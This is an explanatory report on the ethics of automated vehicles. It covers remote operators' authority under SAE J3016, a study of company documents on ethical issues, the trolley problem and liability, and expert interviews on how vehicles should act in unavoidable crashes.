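# What Stakeholders Think About the Ethics of Automated Driving and the Authority of Remote Operators

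## What is a remote operator, and what does authority over a vehicle mean?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with hardware and software, called an automated driving system, that can do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Several companies now run automated taxis or freight lorries with nobody at the wheel. Companies, regulators, researchers, workers and the public disagree about what such a vehicle should do when it cannot avoid a crash, how much its makers should disclose, and who should be in charge when it meets something it cannot handle.

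Much of that last disagreement concerns the remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who monitors, advises, commands or drives it over a network. Remote operators work for the fleet company, the firm that runs the service, either as employees or through a contractor. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has about 70 on duty worldwide at any one time for more than 3,000 vehicles in six US cities, according to company figures in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is over 40 vehicles per operator, too many for a person to watch each one.

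### Where there is no driver on board

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the system divide the driving. Up to Level 2, a human is still the driver and must watch the road and step in when needed, even if the car steers and keeps its speed. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but someone must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, within limits of place, weather or speed that the manufacturer sets. Level 5 has no such limits.

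Driverless taxis belong at Level 4. Their passengers have no driving role, and the system steers, brakes, accelerates, signals, recognises what is on the road and plans each manoeuvre. It need not choose the destination or departure time, which SAE treats separately. SAE also allows a Level 3 vehicle to have no driver on board, provided that the person who must be ready to take over sits at a remote desk. An empty driver's seat therefore does not establish the level, and no test does either. The manufacturer assigns the level according to the role people are meant to have in the vehicle's design.

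When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system has to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term is slightly misleading because SAE's definition allows the vehicle to stop in its lane as well as on the hard shoulder. Stopping in the lane can be quite safe for the passenger but seriously delay an ambulance behind.

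### Monitoring, assistance and driving

In J3016, remote assistance means that a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system still does all the driving. SAE gives two examples. In one, a vehicle cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the person supplies a new path. In the other, a vehicle stops for a large object, and the person sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

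Remote driving means that a person performs part or all of the driving in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating. SAE specifies that the remote driver "has the authority to overrule the ADS" (the automated driving system) in steering and speed, but its definition of remote assistance has no such clause.

SAE has no separate entry for remote monitoring. Researchers generally use the term to mean observing the data a vehicle sends back, such as its position, condition and camera images, without influencing its movement.

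*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, June 2026), a paper by a group from German research institutes, universities and industry, proposes a sharper distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. It divides the vehicle's software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and acting on the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. A person is giving remote assistance if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and is driving if the input goes to the acting stage. The person's physical movements don't determine which it is. For example, a remote operator might turn a steering wheel at a desk to show that he would go around an object, but he is only assisting if the vehicle takes this merely as a sign that the object is real.

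Their terms depart from SAE's in several places:

- SAE ties assistance to a situation that the system cannot manage. Shi and colleagues also let the person start it, for instance by deactivating a vehicle that has a defect.
- SAE's remote driver may be sitting in the back seat, or standing beside the car with a key fob. Shi and colleagues have a control centre at the far end of a wireless network.
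- They use "remote operation" as the general term. SAE has no general term, and avoids "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.
- They mention monitoring but do not treat it as a form of remote operation in its own right, since a person can only monitor usefully when it is clear what to look for.

The new test is clearer than SAE's wording, and it bears on a current dispute over who counts as a driver. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a single additional input can make somebody a driver, and that one could say Waymo's vehicles drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while they wait for help. J3016 partly supports him, because it lists recognising and classifying objects among the parts of driving, and the person who identifies the empty bag is doing that. SAE stipulates that the system still performs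 the whole task. Shi and colleagues would answer that the classification enters at the sensing stage. That settles the case, but it depends on the vehicle's software, which a police officer or a bystander cannot inspect.

### Six powers and a broken-down lorry

Authority is the power to have an instruction carried out even when the vehicle's own system would do otherwise. The word "assistance" doesn't show who has authority, because it covers both answering a question and dictating a path. Separating six powers and applying them to one case helps show who has it.

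A driverless taxi carrying a passenger comes up behind a lorry that has broken down in a narrow street. The only way past crosses a solid centre line, which the system is not permitted to cross, so the taxi stops and requests remote help. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen next. If the obstruction has gone, the remote operator can release the vehicle to continue along its own route. Otherwise, the operator can enter an alternative manoeuvre, or deactivate the system and send someone to the vehicle.

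| Power | Who chooses the path | Who can refuse | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The vehicle's system | Nobody, as there is no instruction | The vehicle stays put, or drives on unwatched if it was moving |
| Answer a question | The system, using the answer | The system may discount the answer | The vehicle waits |
| Approve a manoeuvre | The system proposes; the remote operator accepts or rejects | Either | Before approval the vehicle waits; afterwards the system finishes or stops |
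| Command a manoeuvre | The remote operator | The system, if the design lets it check and replan | The system follows the path it has, or stops |
| Order a stop | The remote operator decides on the stop, the system usually on the place | Ideally nobody, though the system may delay | The order never arrives |
| Steer and brake | The remote operator, from moment to moment | The remote operator overrules the system, though some designs correct the person's input | The vehicle must stop itself at once |

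These are typical arrangements. Designs vary, and companies differ in which powers they grant.

**Watch.** The remote operator opens the camera feed and sees a lorry with its hazard lights on. Watching the feed does not move the vehicle. Shi and colleagues do not require anyone to watch while the system is within the conditions it was built for, so a lost connection matters little at this point.

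A remote operator may **answer a question** from the vehicle, such as whether the lorry is queuing or stranded. If the answer is "stranded", the system can stop waiting and make a new plan. Waymo's vehicles send similar requests. Waymo told California's utilities commission that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a vehicle at a junction with dead traffic lights might request confirmation that it was safe to go through.

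Giving the vehicle information can sometimes do more harm than most commands could, though it looks like the mildest way to intervene. Shi and colleagues warn that when a person marks an area as drivable, the system may ignore an object it had already detected, and can then no longer be relied on to avoid a collision. For example, a remote operator might dismiss a dark shape beside a lorry as a shadow when it is the lorry's driver kneeling at a wheel, and the vehicle could then hit the driver. Shi and colleagues therefore require continuous monitoring whenever help takes the vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for.

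**Approve a manoeuvre.** The system works out a path across the centre line, displays it and waits for the remote operator's approval. In a variant that *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested for roadworks, the operator picks one of several paths. Either way, the operator can reject a path but cannot draw a better one. If every path on the screen passes too close to the kneeling driver, the only sensible choice is to reject them all, and the taxi stays where it is. The taxi crosses the line only if the system proposes a path and the operator approves it, so a mistake by one of them need not cause a crash, but either can leave the passenger stuck.

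**Command a manoeuvre.** The remote operator decides that the taxi will go round, and how. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one method, in which the operator clicks a series of points on the screen, and software fits them into a path and sends it to the vehicle. The vehicle tries to follow the path, but it may deviate from the points because of what it perceives around it, and it makes the final decision. This method tolerates network delay fairly well because the system handles the fine control. But the command is close to a suggestion because the vehicle can decline it, so the remote operator chooses the path without having authority over it.

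In another method, trajectory guidance, the person gives the vehicle a complete trajectory to follow and takes over both perception and planning. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) presents the technique as an enhanced kind of remote driving, whereas SAE's roadworks example, in which a person also supplies a path, counts as assistance. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, the classification would presumably depend on whether the trajectory passes through the vehicle's planner, which can reject it, or goes straight to the controller.

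**Order a stop.** The taxi is pulling out when the remote operator notices a motorcycle coming the other way. He doesn't choose a path or need a steering wheel to order a stop, but this order may carry more authority than the previous command, because it is of little use if the system can reject it. It also doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of remote assistance and remote driving. Wolf and colleagues put it in a separate category, "remote intervention". Shi and colleagues, who include Wolf, give deactivating a defective vehicle as an example of assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight in its definition of remote driving, which could well cover an emergency stop.

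Stopping can also be dangerous. A taxi that stops across the centre line while overtaking may be in more danger than one that completes the pass. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vehicle always reaches its stopped state safely, and concede that otherwise an emergency stop would have to override the system. A remote operator's order to stop also can't reach the vehicle if the network drops, so the vehicle must be able to detect a lost connection and stop on its own. Shi and colleagues list this among the vehicle-side safety functions.

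**Steer and brake.** Lastly, the remote operator drives the taxi round the lorry by video. Here the operator has the most authority and depends most on the network. SAE describes a parking feature in which the car moves only while a person outside it holds down a button. Driving over a network needs a similar safeguard, so that the taxi stops if it loses the operator's signal. The operator's authority can still have limits. Under "shared control", which *Trajectory Guidance* describes, an onboard controller checks the operator's steering and alters it if safety requires.

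Whether a remote operator commands or steers a vehicle can also change how engineers classify it. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee said that in a passing manoeuvre much like this one, the vehicle is Level 3 if a person drives it past from a distance, but Level 4 if it carries out the person's instructions. This distinction is too simple to be a general rule, because J3016 also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure, after which a remote driver takes it back to the yard. The level seems to depend on whether the vehicle needed the person to reach safety.

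### Who has a stake

Manufacturers and software developers have reason to want a system that can refuse a remote operator's instructions, because they tested the system but not the judgement of an operator who bypasses its checks. But if the system refuses too often, their vehicles will block the road. The fleet company then loses trips and has to send staff to the scene. It also pays to train the remote operators. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium under SAE, published guidance on that training in August 2026, with public trust as one of its aims.

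Remote operators have their jobs at stake, and may be blamed when something goes wrong. An operator who can command the vehicle may be held responsible for harm to a pedestrian the cameras never showed, while one who cannot may have to watch the vehicle do the wrong thing. Regulators need to know which operators count as drivers, because duties and liability can depend on it, and they don't want companies to escape those duties by using a milder term for the role. Researchers want access to real operations and terms that let them compare studies. Wolf and colleagues report that there is no scientific documentation of the methods that companies such as Waymo and Zoox use.

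Remote operators can help passengers out of a stalled trip, though passengers may not know who helped them. Shi and colleagues leave open whether and how to tell passengers what kind of remote operation is affecting their journey. Other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. During the eleven peak hours of the San Francisco power cut, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area for at least some of the time. At the scene of a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo taxi and, in contact with the company, spend nearly a minute disengaging the system and driving the car into a garage. Axios reported that, according to Waymo, the whole episode took less than three minutes.

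## Which ethical issues do companies and academics each put first?

Companies and academics both put safety first when they write about the ethics of automated vehicles, but they mean different things by it. Academics have written mostly about whom a vehicle should endanger when it cannot avoid a crash, while companies have written about sensors, testing and who is at fault. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) found this by comparing academic papers with company reports. It also found that companies differ over the authority of remote operators, though the evidence for that is thin.

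### How the comparison worked

The Delft University of Technology team began with a list of issues that the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff had compiled from 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines. They dropped one issue and kept the other 21, which ranged from safety and cybersecurity to whistle-blower protection.

The researchers searched Scopus and Google Scholar for academic papers and added five found by other means, for a total of 720 records. Removing 324 duplicates left 396. They excluded another 158, mostly because the paper was off topic (85) or they could not get the full text (47). Of the remaining 238 papers, 195 were theoretical and 43 were empirical.

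For the industry side, they took the 66 companies that held a California permit to test automated vehicles in June 2020. They asked these companies for business and technical reports from the previous five years and searched their websites. Only PDF files counted, since a web page might later disappear. This produced 86 documents from 29 companies, among them Waymo, Tesla, GM Cruise, Zoox and Toyota. The team read the documents for statements with ethical content, then ran a program that counted keywords for each issue, and used the counts to correct their first reading. Martins Martinho Bessa, Chorus and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Ethical Issues in Focus by the Autonomous Vehicles Industry*, published the keywords and the relevant extracts, so others can check the coding. (Martins Martinho Bessa is Martinho's full surname.)

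The team ranked the 21 issues by how many of the 29 companies raised each one. Safety and cybersecurity came first, followed by the common good and sustainability, then human oversight, control and auditing, then the link between science and policy. Privacy was eighth, accountability ninth and explainability fifteenth. No company addressed fairness and non-discrimination, hidden costs or responsible research funding.

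This ranking is a rough guide to what companies care about, because a company that mentions an issue once counts as much as one that devotes a chapter to it. Martinho and colleagues note that relatively few companies raise accountability, but those that do discuss it thoroughly. Several of the documents were sustainability reports, which may help explain why sustainability ranks second.

The team give no matching ranking for the academic papers. The only frequency they report is that more than half of the 238 papers refer to the trolley problem. Their claim that academics also put safety first depends on treating the trolley problem as a safety issue. A separate literature review, *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (2021), also lists safety as the first priority, which gives the claim some independent support.

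The absence of fairness from the company reports is harder to explain, because fairness was by then a standard heading in ethics guidelines. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) made it one of seven requirements for the automotive sector in *AI4People*, and their committee included people from industry. However, the committee took its seven headings from a European Commission expert group, so the inclusion of fairness is weak evidence of what companies would have raised unprompted.

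### The trolley problem and its critics

The philosopher Philippa Foot popularised the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people working on the track. The problem is whether someone should divert it onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead.

Automated vehicles seemed to make this a practical question, because programmers have to decide in advance how a vehicle will behave in a crash. Martinho and colleagues break the argument into seven steps:

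1. Automated vehicles ought to save lives.
2. They will still meet some extreme traffic situations.
3. Some of these will require difficult moral decisions.
4. Such decisions resemble the trolley problem.
5. The best way to handle them is some option *x*.
6. Engineers can program *x*.
7. Therefore engineers should program *x*.

Most of the academic dispute is about whether real crashes resemble the trolley problem, and what *x* should be.

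Critics such as the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich object to comparing automated driving with the trolley problem. They argue that trolley cases would be very rare on the road, and that the person at the switch knows who will die, whereas a vehicle has only probabilities. The comparison also requires a vehicle with enough control to choose a victim but not enough to avoid hitting anyone, which critics call inconsistent. Finally, it requires somebody to make an explicit choice, but a vehicle's behaviour might come from a design that involves no such choice.

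The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, because a vehicle that no longer has room to stop may still be able to steer. In an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, a bus swerves into an automated vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Defenders call this a "weak" trolley case, because the decision is about who bears slightly more risk rather than who certainly dies. They accept that such cases will be rare but argue that engineers still have to plan for them.

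Another, more modest defence of the trolley problem is that philosophers can use artificial cases to work out moral principles, which engineers can then use in design without putting trolley cases into the software. Objections about realism barely weaken this defence, since people's responses to an unrealistic case can still show what they think matters. But someone then has to translate the principles into instructions that work when the vehicle's software cannot determine whether the shape ahead is a person.

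Scholars disagree about how an automated vehicle should decide whom to protect in an unavoidable accident. Some would program a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which minimises total harm; deontology, which starts from duties and prohibitions; or a theory based on the work of John Rawls, which gives priority to whoever would be worst off. Others would aggregate public preferences, such as those collected by the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a vehicle should spare. Those preferences can conflict with each other and with official guidance. Surveys have found that people approve of vehicles that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but would rather ride in one that protects them. Moral Machine respondents strongly favoured sparing children, while Germany's ethics code for automated driving prohibits distinctions by personal features when an accident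 is unavoidable. "The Moral Machine Experiment", the paper that reported those responses, argues that policy need not follow public preferences, but that it would be hard to justify giving children no special status.

The figure of "more than half" covers all papers that refer to the trolley problem, including any that argue everyone should stop discussing it. It therefore shows that the problem shaped the academic debate up to 2020, but not that most academics thought it important.

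Academics have continued to study crash dilemmas since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses more than 40 million decisions from the Moral Machine and compares the same three families of theory on points such as public acceptance, legality and ease of calculation. Other academics have turned to ordinary traffic, the subject of *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025).

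### What companies wrote instead

None of the 29 companies described a trolley case, but they accepted that crashes would continue. Toyota wrote that no automated driving system was likely to prevent them entirely, and Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, expected that it might be involved in one. Companies referred to rare and dangerous situations as "edge cases" and described how they tested for them, often in simulation.

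Nuro came closest to discussing a moral dilemma. It said that if a collision was unavoidable, its vehicle could put the safety of people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Martinho and colleagues suspect that Nuro could be more open because its vehicles carry no passengers. That seems right, as few customers would object if a vehicle damaged their goods to protect people.

Other companies made moral choices without presenting them as such. Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology subsidiary, wrote that a vehicle passing a parked car should go slowly enough to avoid a child who steps out from behind it. Deciding how cautious to be about hidden pedestrians means deciding how much to delay everyone to protect a few people who may not be there.

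*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), which the team quote for another purpose, is an even clearer example. It was written on behalf of eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Intel and Volkswagen. It says that it may be acceptable for an automated vehicle to be slightly less safe than a human driver in rare scenarios, provided that it is safer overall. This is a view about who may bear a risk for the benefit of others. It would matter a good deal if those scenarios mostly involved wheelchair users, for example, but none of the 29 companies addressed fairness.

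### Designing to avoid blame

Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies seem to favour designs with the lowest risk of liability. In 2015, Honda asked for laws to settle who would be responsible for accidents. BMW wanted a "black box" to record data that would help divide responsibility between human and machine. Nissan warned investors that manufacturers might face more claims as people did less of the driving.

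Intel proposed a mathematical rule for fault, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule defines dangerous situations and the proper response to them, and whoever fails to respond that way is at fault. Mobileye claimed that a vehicle following the rule would never cause an accident. Intel said such a vehicle would always brake in time for a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". Toyota also aimed for a vehicle that would never be responsible for a crash.

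A rule of this kind aims to keep a vehicle from being responsible for a crash, so the vehicle can still hit someone and remain blameless if the other party failed to respond properly. The lawyer Stephen Wu has described how ethics and liability might then conflict. In his example, a manufacturer must decide in advance what a vehicle should do when it is about to hit several people. If the vehicle swerves towards a smaller group, fewer people die, but a court may award punitive damages because the manufacturer targeted them on purpose. If it stays on course, more people die, but the manufacturer owes only compensation. If it tries to avoid everyone, it may save them all or kill the most, and according to Wu the manufacturer has the lowest liability either way.

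Martinho and colleagues point out that this simplifies the law and has the same faults as the trolley problem. Still, it suggests that the companies may be silent on dilemmas because a published rule about whom to hit could become evidence of intent in court, though none of them gave that reason.

The evidence on liability supports a weaker conclusion than the team's. Crash recorders and collision-avoidance software reduce a company's legal exposure, but they also help investigators and save lives. It is unclear from the documents which motive came first, or what a company would do if the safer design were harder to defend in court.

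### Does the vehicle or the remote operator prevail?

The study's focus on remote operators comes from a theory of *meaningful human control* that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The theory has two conditions. Under "tracking", the vehicle must respond to relevant human moral reasons and adjust to the intentions of its designer or operator. Under "tracing", at least one person must understand what the system can really do and be able to bear moral responsibility for its actions. If it is unclear who that person is, there may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

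Tracking led the team to ask whose decision prevails when the vehicle and the operator disagree. They note that simply choosing the human is a problem because people supervising automation pay less attention as it becomes more reliable, so an operator who has lost track of the situation might overrule the vehicle.

The paper reports that companies differed on whether the vehicle or the remote operator should have final authority. It places Mercedes-Benz and Intel among those favoring the vehicle, quoting a statement that vehicles keep "their own decision authority". It places AutoX, a robotaxi developer, among those favoring the operator, because AutoX wrote in 2018 that remote staff could check the system's decisions and "correct or overwrite them when unexpected errors occur". Zoox said its operators would be available day and night to guide a vehicle past a traffic-light failure or an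 obstruction, but did not specify whose decision would prevail. Uber and AImotive wrote about test staff who could take manual control.

The Mercedes-Benz and Intel statement comes from the eleven-company paper by Wood and colleagues, in a passage about cybersecurity rather than remote operation. The concern is that attackers might corrupt data the vehicle receives from outside, such as satellite positioning signals or messages from a company's back office, so the vehicle should consider the data but make its own decision. "Back office" could be stretched to include a remote control centre, but the passage mentions operations staff only to discuss what information they may see. The same paper allows "indirect teleoperation if necessary" for its example of a driverless urban fleet. BMW and Continental, also among the 29 companies in the study, put their names to the paper just as Mercedes-Benz's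 parent and Intel did, and all eleven companies reserved the right to depart from it.

AutoX is therefore the only company that clearly addressed a remote operator's power to overrule the vehicle. Its statement is still ambiguous, because "overwrite" could mean steering the vehicle or sending it a new path, and AutoX did not say whether the vehicle could refuse. The study is good evidence that companies differed in how they described remote operation in 2018 and 2019, but it is a weak basis for concluding that they had adopted opposing policies.

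Lütge and colleagues proposed a more definite rule, though it applies to people inside the vehicle. Up to Level 3, a person should be able to override the system at any time. At Level 4, they should be able to do so only when it does not undermine the vehicle's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay, because a sudden intervention could disrupt a manoeuvre already under way. At Level 5, no override is necessary.

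### Limits of the evidence

Companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, and Martinho and colleagues describe the tone as overwhelmingly positive. Engineers may regularly discuss topics that the reports leave out. The study also has no documents from 37 of the 66 permit holders, and its PDF-only rule excluded blog posts and other web pages from the rest.

The team acknowledge two further problems. Companies may use a word like "accountability" in different senses, which a keyword count can fail to distinguish. And a list of issues drawn from ethics guidelines leaves out informed consent and the acceptance of risk, which may be among the most important issues for pedestrians. To address these problems, the team recommend interviews and time spent inside companies. Other researchers have since interviewed people in the industry about crashes.

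The study's age matters most for its finding on remote operators. In June 2020, two companies had permission to test in California without a driver on board, and none had a deployment permit. Most of the 29 companies were describing a job that hardly existed yet, so their statements are a poor guide to current practice. Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) restates the same seven findings in her doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Repeating the study with documents from 2025 or 2026 would be a harder test, because companies now have to account for stalled vehicles and working control centres.

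## What do engineers and regulators think a vehicle should do when a crash is unavoidable?

Engineers who build automated vehicles disagree about whom a vehicle should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone. A University of Basel team interviewed 46 experts in 2022 and 2023. The experts' most common reason for their choices was saving more lives, but several would let a vehicle's passengers die rather than send it onto a pavement. Only three regulators took part, so the interviews are weak evidence of what regulators think. The closest thing to an official answer is a set of rules from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017).

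### One set of interviews behind three papers

The Basel team has published three papers on these interviews:

- Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024), in *Bearing the weight*, reported what 24 experts working in Switzerland thought about ethics, responsibility and the need for guidance. The paper gives no answers to particular crash scenarios.
- Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, reported how 46 experts responded to two invented crashes.
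- Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *That's just weird*, reported whether 46 experts saw a difference between a vehicle and a human driver deciding to kill.

These three findings are not independent, because they come from the same project. Of the 46 experts, 24 are from a Swiss group, almost certainly the experts in the first paper, and 22 are from an international group. The project's data record, SWISSUbase's *Proactive Ethical Approach to Responsible Automation (PEpp)*, gives one collection period, 21 March 2022 to 27 July 2023, and lists the first two papers as results. The third paper gives the same dates and calls the other two companion articles. Elger (2025) also archived the Swiss and international interviews as one dataset, *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts*.

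Of the 46 experts, 33 had worked directly on automated vehicles, for example by writing motion-planning software, running a company or testing vehicles on public roads. Ten came from related fields such as traffic management, and three were regulators working in Switzerland, the European Union and a US state. The team chose people with relevant experience, asked them to suggest others, and stopped when further interviews produced nothing significantly new.

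A sample like this is good for finding out what reasons experts have. If the team had picked 46 experts at random, they would have had about a 90% chance of hearing a view held by one expert in twenty. But the sample is poor for measuring how common a view is. Seventeen experts, or 37%, appealed to saving more lives. Even with random selection, the true share could be from about a quarter to a half, and people who recommend each other may well think alike. Experts may also accept reasons they did not mention, because the interviewers did not ask everyone about every reason. Milford and colleagues say that they did not aim for results that generalise, and that nearly all the participants worked in Western countries.

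### Two pedestrians and a boulder

In the first scenario, a vehicle comes round a blind bend, two pedestrians are in the road, and it has to hit one of them. The interviewer said nothing about who the pedestrians were and asked what the expert would want to know before programming a response.

In the second scenario, a boulder falls in front of a vehicle travelling at speed. The vehicle can hit the boulder and kill its own occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

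The interviewers then changed the details to challenge whatever answer the expert had given. They might add people, change someone's age, make someone pregnant, or put one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. The experts responded as follows:

| Response to the changes | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their answer in both scenarios | 8 |
| Changed it only for the two pedestrians | 6 |
| Changed it only for the boulder | 2 |
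| Changed neither answer | 13 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
| Avoided the choice | 6 |

One of the six who avoided the choice objected that a car would have more than two options and should decide by distributing risk.

In the first scenario, a single detail could change a participant's answer. Nothing distinguishes the two pedestrians until the interviewer suggests that one is on the wrong side of the road. Participant 5 then quickly changed their answer, reasoning that people have some responsibility not to jaywalk. Participant 16 would program the vehicle to hit the person who was breaking the law. Participant 41 refused to count this against anyone, saying the idea of jaywalking is unethical because it takes public space away from people, but would steer towards the side with fewer people if the numbers differed.

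Fourteen experts changed their answer about the pedestrians and ten changed their answer about the boulder. This doesn't show that they held firmer views about the boulder, because the interviewers chose each challenge to fit the previous answer and almost always presented the pedestrians first. For the same reason, Milford and colleagues say they cannot tell whether experts cared more about numbers or about traffic rules.

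The counts may also contain some errors. *All things equal* attributes a remark about saving a school bus to Participant 12, as an example of wavering. A table in the same paper attributes almost the same words to Participant 9, but leaves out the second thoughts and classes the remark as a change of opinion. *That's just weird* credits the same sentence to both Participant 3 and Participant 5. These look like editing slips and don't cast much doubt on the range of views, but a difference of one or two experts in the counts means little.

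### The reasons experts gave

The 17 experts who appealed to the number of lives reasoned in different ways. Participant 44 would save a thousand people over one, and saw no strong reason to treat two against one differently. Participant 8 accepted that numbers matter at some point, but set a much higher threshold. Participant 14 argued on practical grounds that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so giving the group more room is safer. This argument would weaken if vehicles became better at predicting what groups do. Participant 36 rejected deciding by numbers, pointing out that doctors may not kill a healthy person and use the organs to save ten others.

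Milford and colleagues think that many of these experts cared about the effect of deaths on the community rather than the number of lives lost. They base this on phrases such as "least impact possible" and "less painful". These phrases seem like weak evidence, because they could simply mean fewer deaths.

Ten experts put great weight on traffic rules. Some thought following them was a matter of fairness. Participant 31 said that roads are for cars and pavements for pedestrians, so the vehicle should stay on the road even if its passengers die. Others were worried about engineering. Participant 11 argued that once programmers allow a vehicle to break a rule in one case, they have to list every other exception and can never finish, and that swerving may cause something worse.

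Even someone who only wants to minimise deaths should find the engineering argument appealing, because a simple rule could save more lives overall than software that misjudges individual cases. However, the argument supports staying in lane as a general rule, and it is weaker when the vehicle can clearly detect that swerving is safe. For ordinary driving, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which also draws on expert interviews, proposes letting vehicles depart from the law in limited ways when there is a good justification.

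Ten experts appealed to responsibility or to who had created the risk. Eight of the 46 stood by their answer about the boulder for this reason, saying that the passenger had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian had not. Participant 45 applied the same reasoning to children in the vehicle, saying that their parents had accepted the danger for them.

Responsibility is a plausible reason not to swerve, but it does not apply to the children, who did not choose anything. It is also less clear who created the risk if automated vehicles are safer than ordinary cars, since someone who takes a driverless taxi instead of driving may have made the street safer for the pedestrian.

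Three experts would protect the passenger however the interviewer changed the scenario. Participant 25 said that drivers try to save themselves and nobody blames them, so people should accept the same from a machine. Participant 46 had heard from several companies that the people inside the vehicle come first. That account is second-hand, but the press reported in 2016 that Mercedes-Benz would give priority to the occupants of its cars, and the company was widely criticised for it.

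Five experts wanted to know whether the people at risk were good, or valuable to society. Participant 18 would save one delightful person rather than five serial killers. No vehicle could determine people's character or social value in the moments before a crash, and few people would want a fleet company to keep the records it would need.

### Is it different if a machine decides to kill?

Sixteen experts said that a vehicle's decisions come from outside it, mostly from the people who design it. Participant 2 saw no real difference between a human and a vehicle acting in a crash, and Participant 33 said that when a vehicle takes a life, a human has still decided to take it. Participant 8 compared the data that shape a system to a person's upbringing. Participant 6 compared a vehicle that kills someone to a lion that does so, because people don't judge the lion by moral rules.

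These experts drew different conclusions. If designers make the decision, they can be held accountable for it, which would keep responsibility with humans. But Participant 10 opposed letting the vehicle kill anyone in a dilemma because they did not know whose morals it would follow. They did not explain what the vehicle should do instead.

Other experts thought a machine's decision was different in kind from a human's, and worse. Some said machines lack empathy, gut feeling or intuition. Participant 9 found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird". Participant 17 worried that every vehicle with the same software would respond to the same crash in the same way, whereas human drivers would respond in different ways.

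Variety does not seem to make drivers' decisions better, since a pedestrian gains nothing from depending on which driver comes round the bend. A better reason to worry about uniformity is that a mistake in the software can recur in every vehicle that runs it. Participant 5 saw an advantage in writing the decision down, because programmers would have to state their principles and could remove the inconsistencies in human reasoning.

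Six experts were concerned that nobody could trace how a vehicle had reached its decision. Participant 18 asked whether an ethics committee, a programmer or someone else would have forced the decision. Programmers could be making the decisions even if the decisions are opaque, though Milford and colleagues find it contradictory to say both. A team can build and train a system, and be responsible for releasing it, without being able to explain why it turned left, which makes a responsibility gap possible.

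Some experts preferred the machine to decide. They argued mainly that a driver in an emergency has no time to think. Participant 24 said that a human reflex is not a real decision, whereas a vehicle could understand its surroundings better. Participant 35 added that machines do not get tired and can share what they learn. Participant 39 pointed out that a company could change how all its vehicles drive past a school by the next day, while changing the habits of local drivers might take 40 years.

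Participant 45 thought some bereaved families might find a death easier to accept if there was no "face to blame". Other families might find having no one to blame the hardest part, and the interviews contain no evidence either way.

Most of this support came with conditions. Participants 7 and 20 would prefer the machine if they could know how it decides. Participant 11 wanted proof that the machine's choice was better than every alternative, but didn't say how to measure that. Participant 40 assumed that the vehicle would react at least as fast as a human. Participant 24 was unsure that the technology was good enough yet, and Participant 14 thought it was very far off. They spoke in 2022 or 2023, so their doubts don't concern current vehicles.

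Participant 29 would hold machines to a higher standard because they have more time and forethought. Participant 5 went further and saw a kind of intent in a response prepared in advance that is absent when a driver panics, but also expected a future system to decide better than a human under stress. Since one person could hold several of these views, the experts don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents. Milford and colleagues conclude that most had fundamental questions about letting vehicles decide, but do not say how many.

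A few experts wanted a human to keep control. Participant 21 would let the vehicle's users take over at any time, while Participant 11 said that a human must approve either the rule or the action. In an unavoidable crash, a remote operator would have no time to look at the video, choose a victim and send a command, so human control has to come from whoever approves the software's rule beforehand.

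### Who should write the rule?

Many of the 24 Swiss experts in *Bearing the weight* did not want to be the one who decides what a vehicle should do in an unavoidable crash. Fifteen brought up collisions, but six of those thought dilemmas about collisions were too rare to take seriously. Twelve said programmers or designers, in some cases including themselves, bore some moral responsibility for how vehicles behave. Nine named the manufacturers, and five said they personally had no responsibility.

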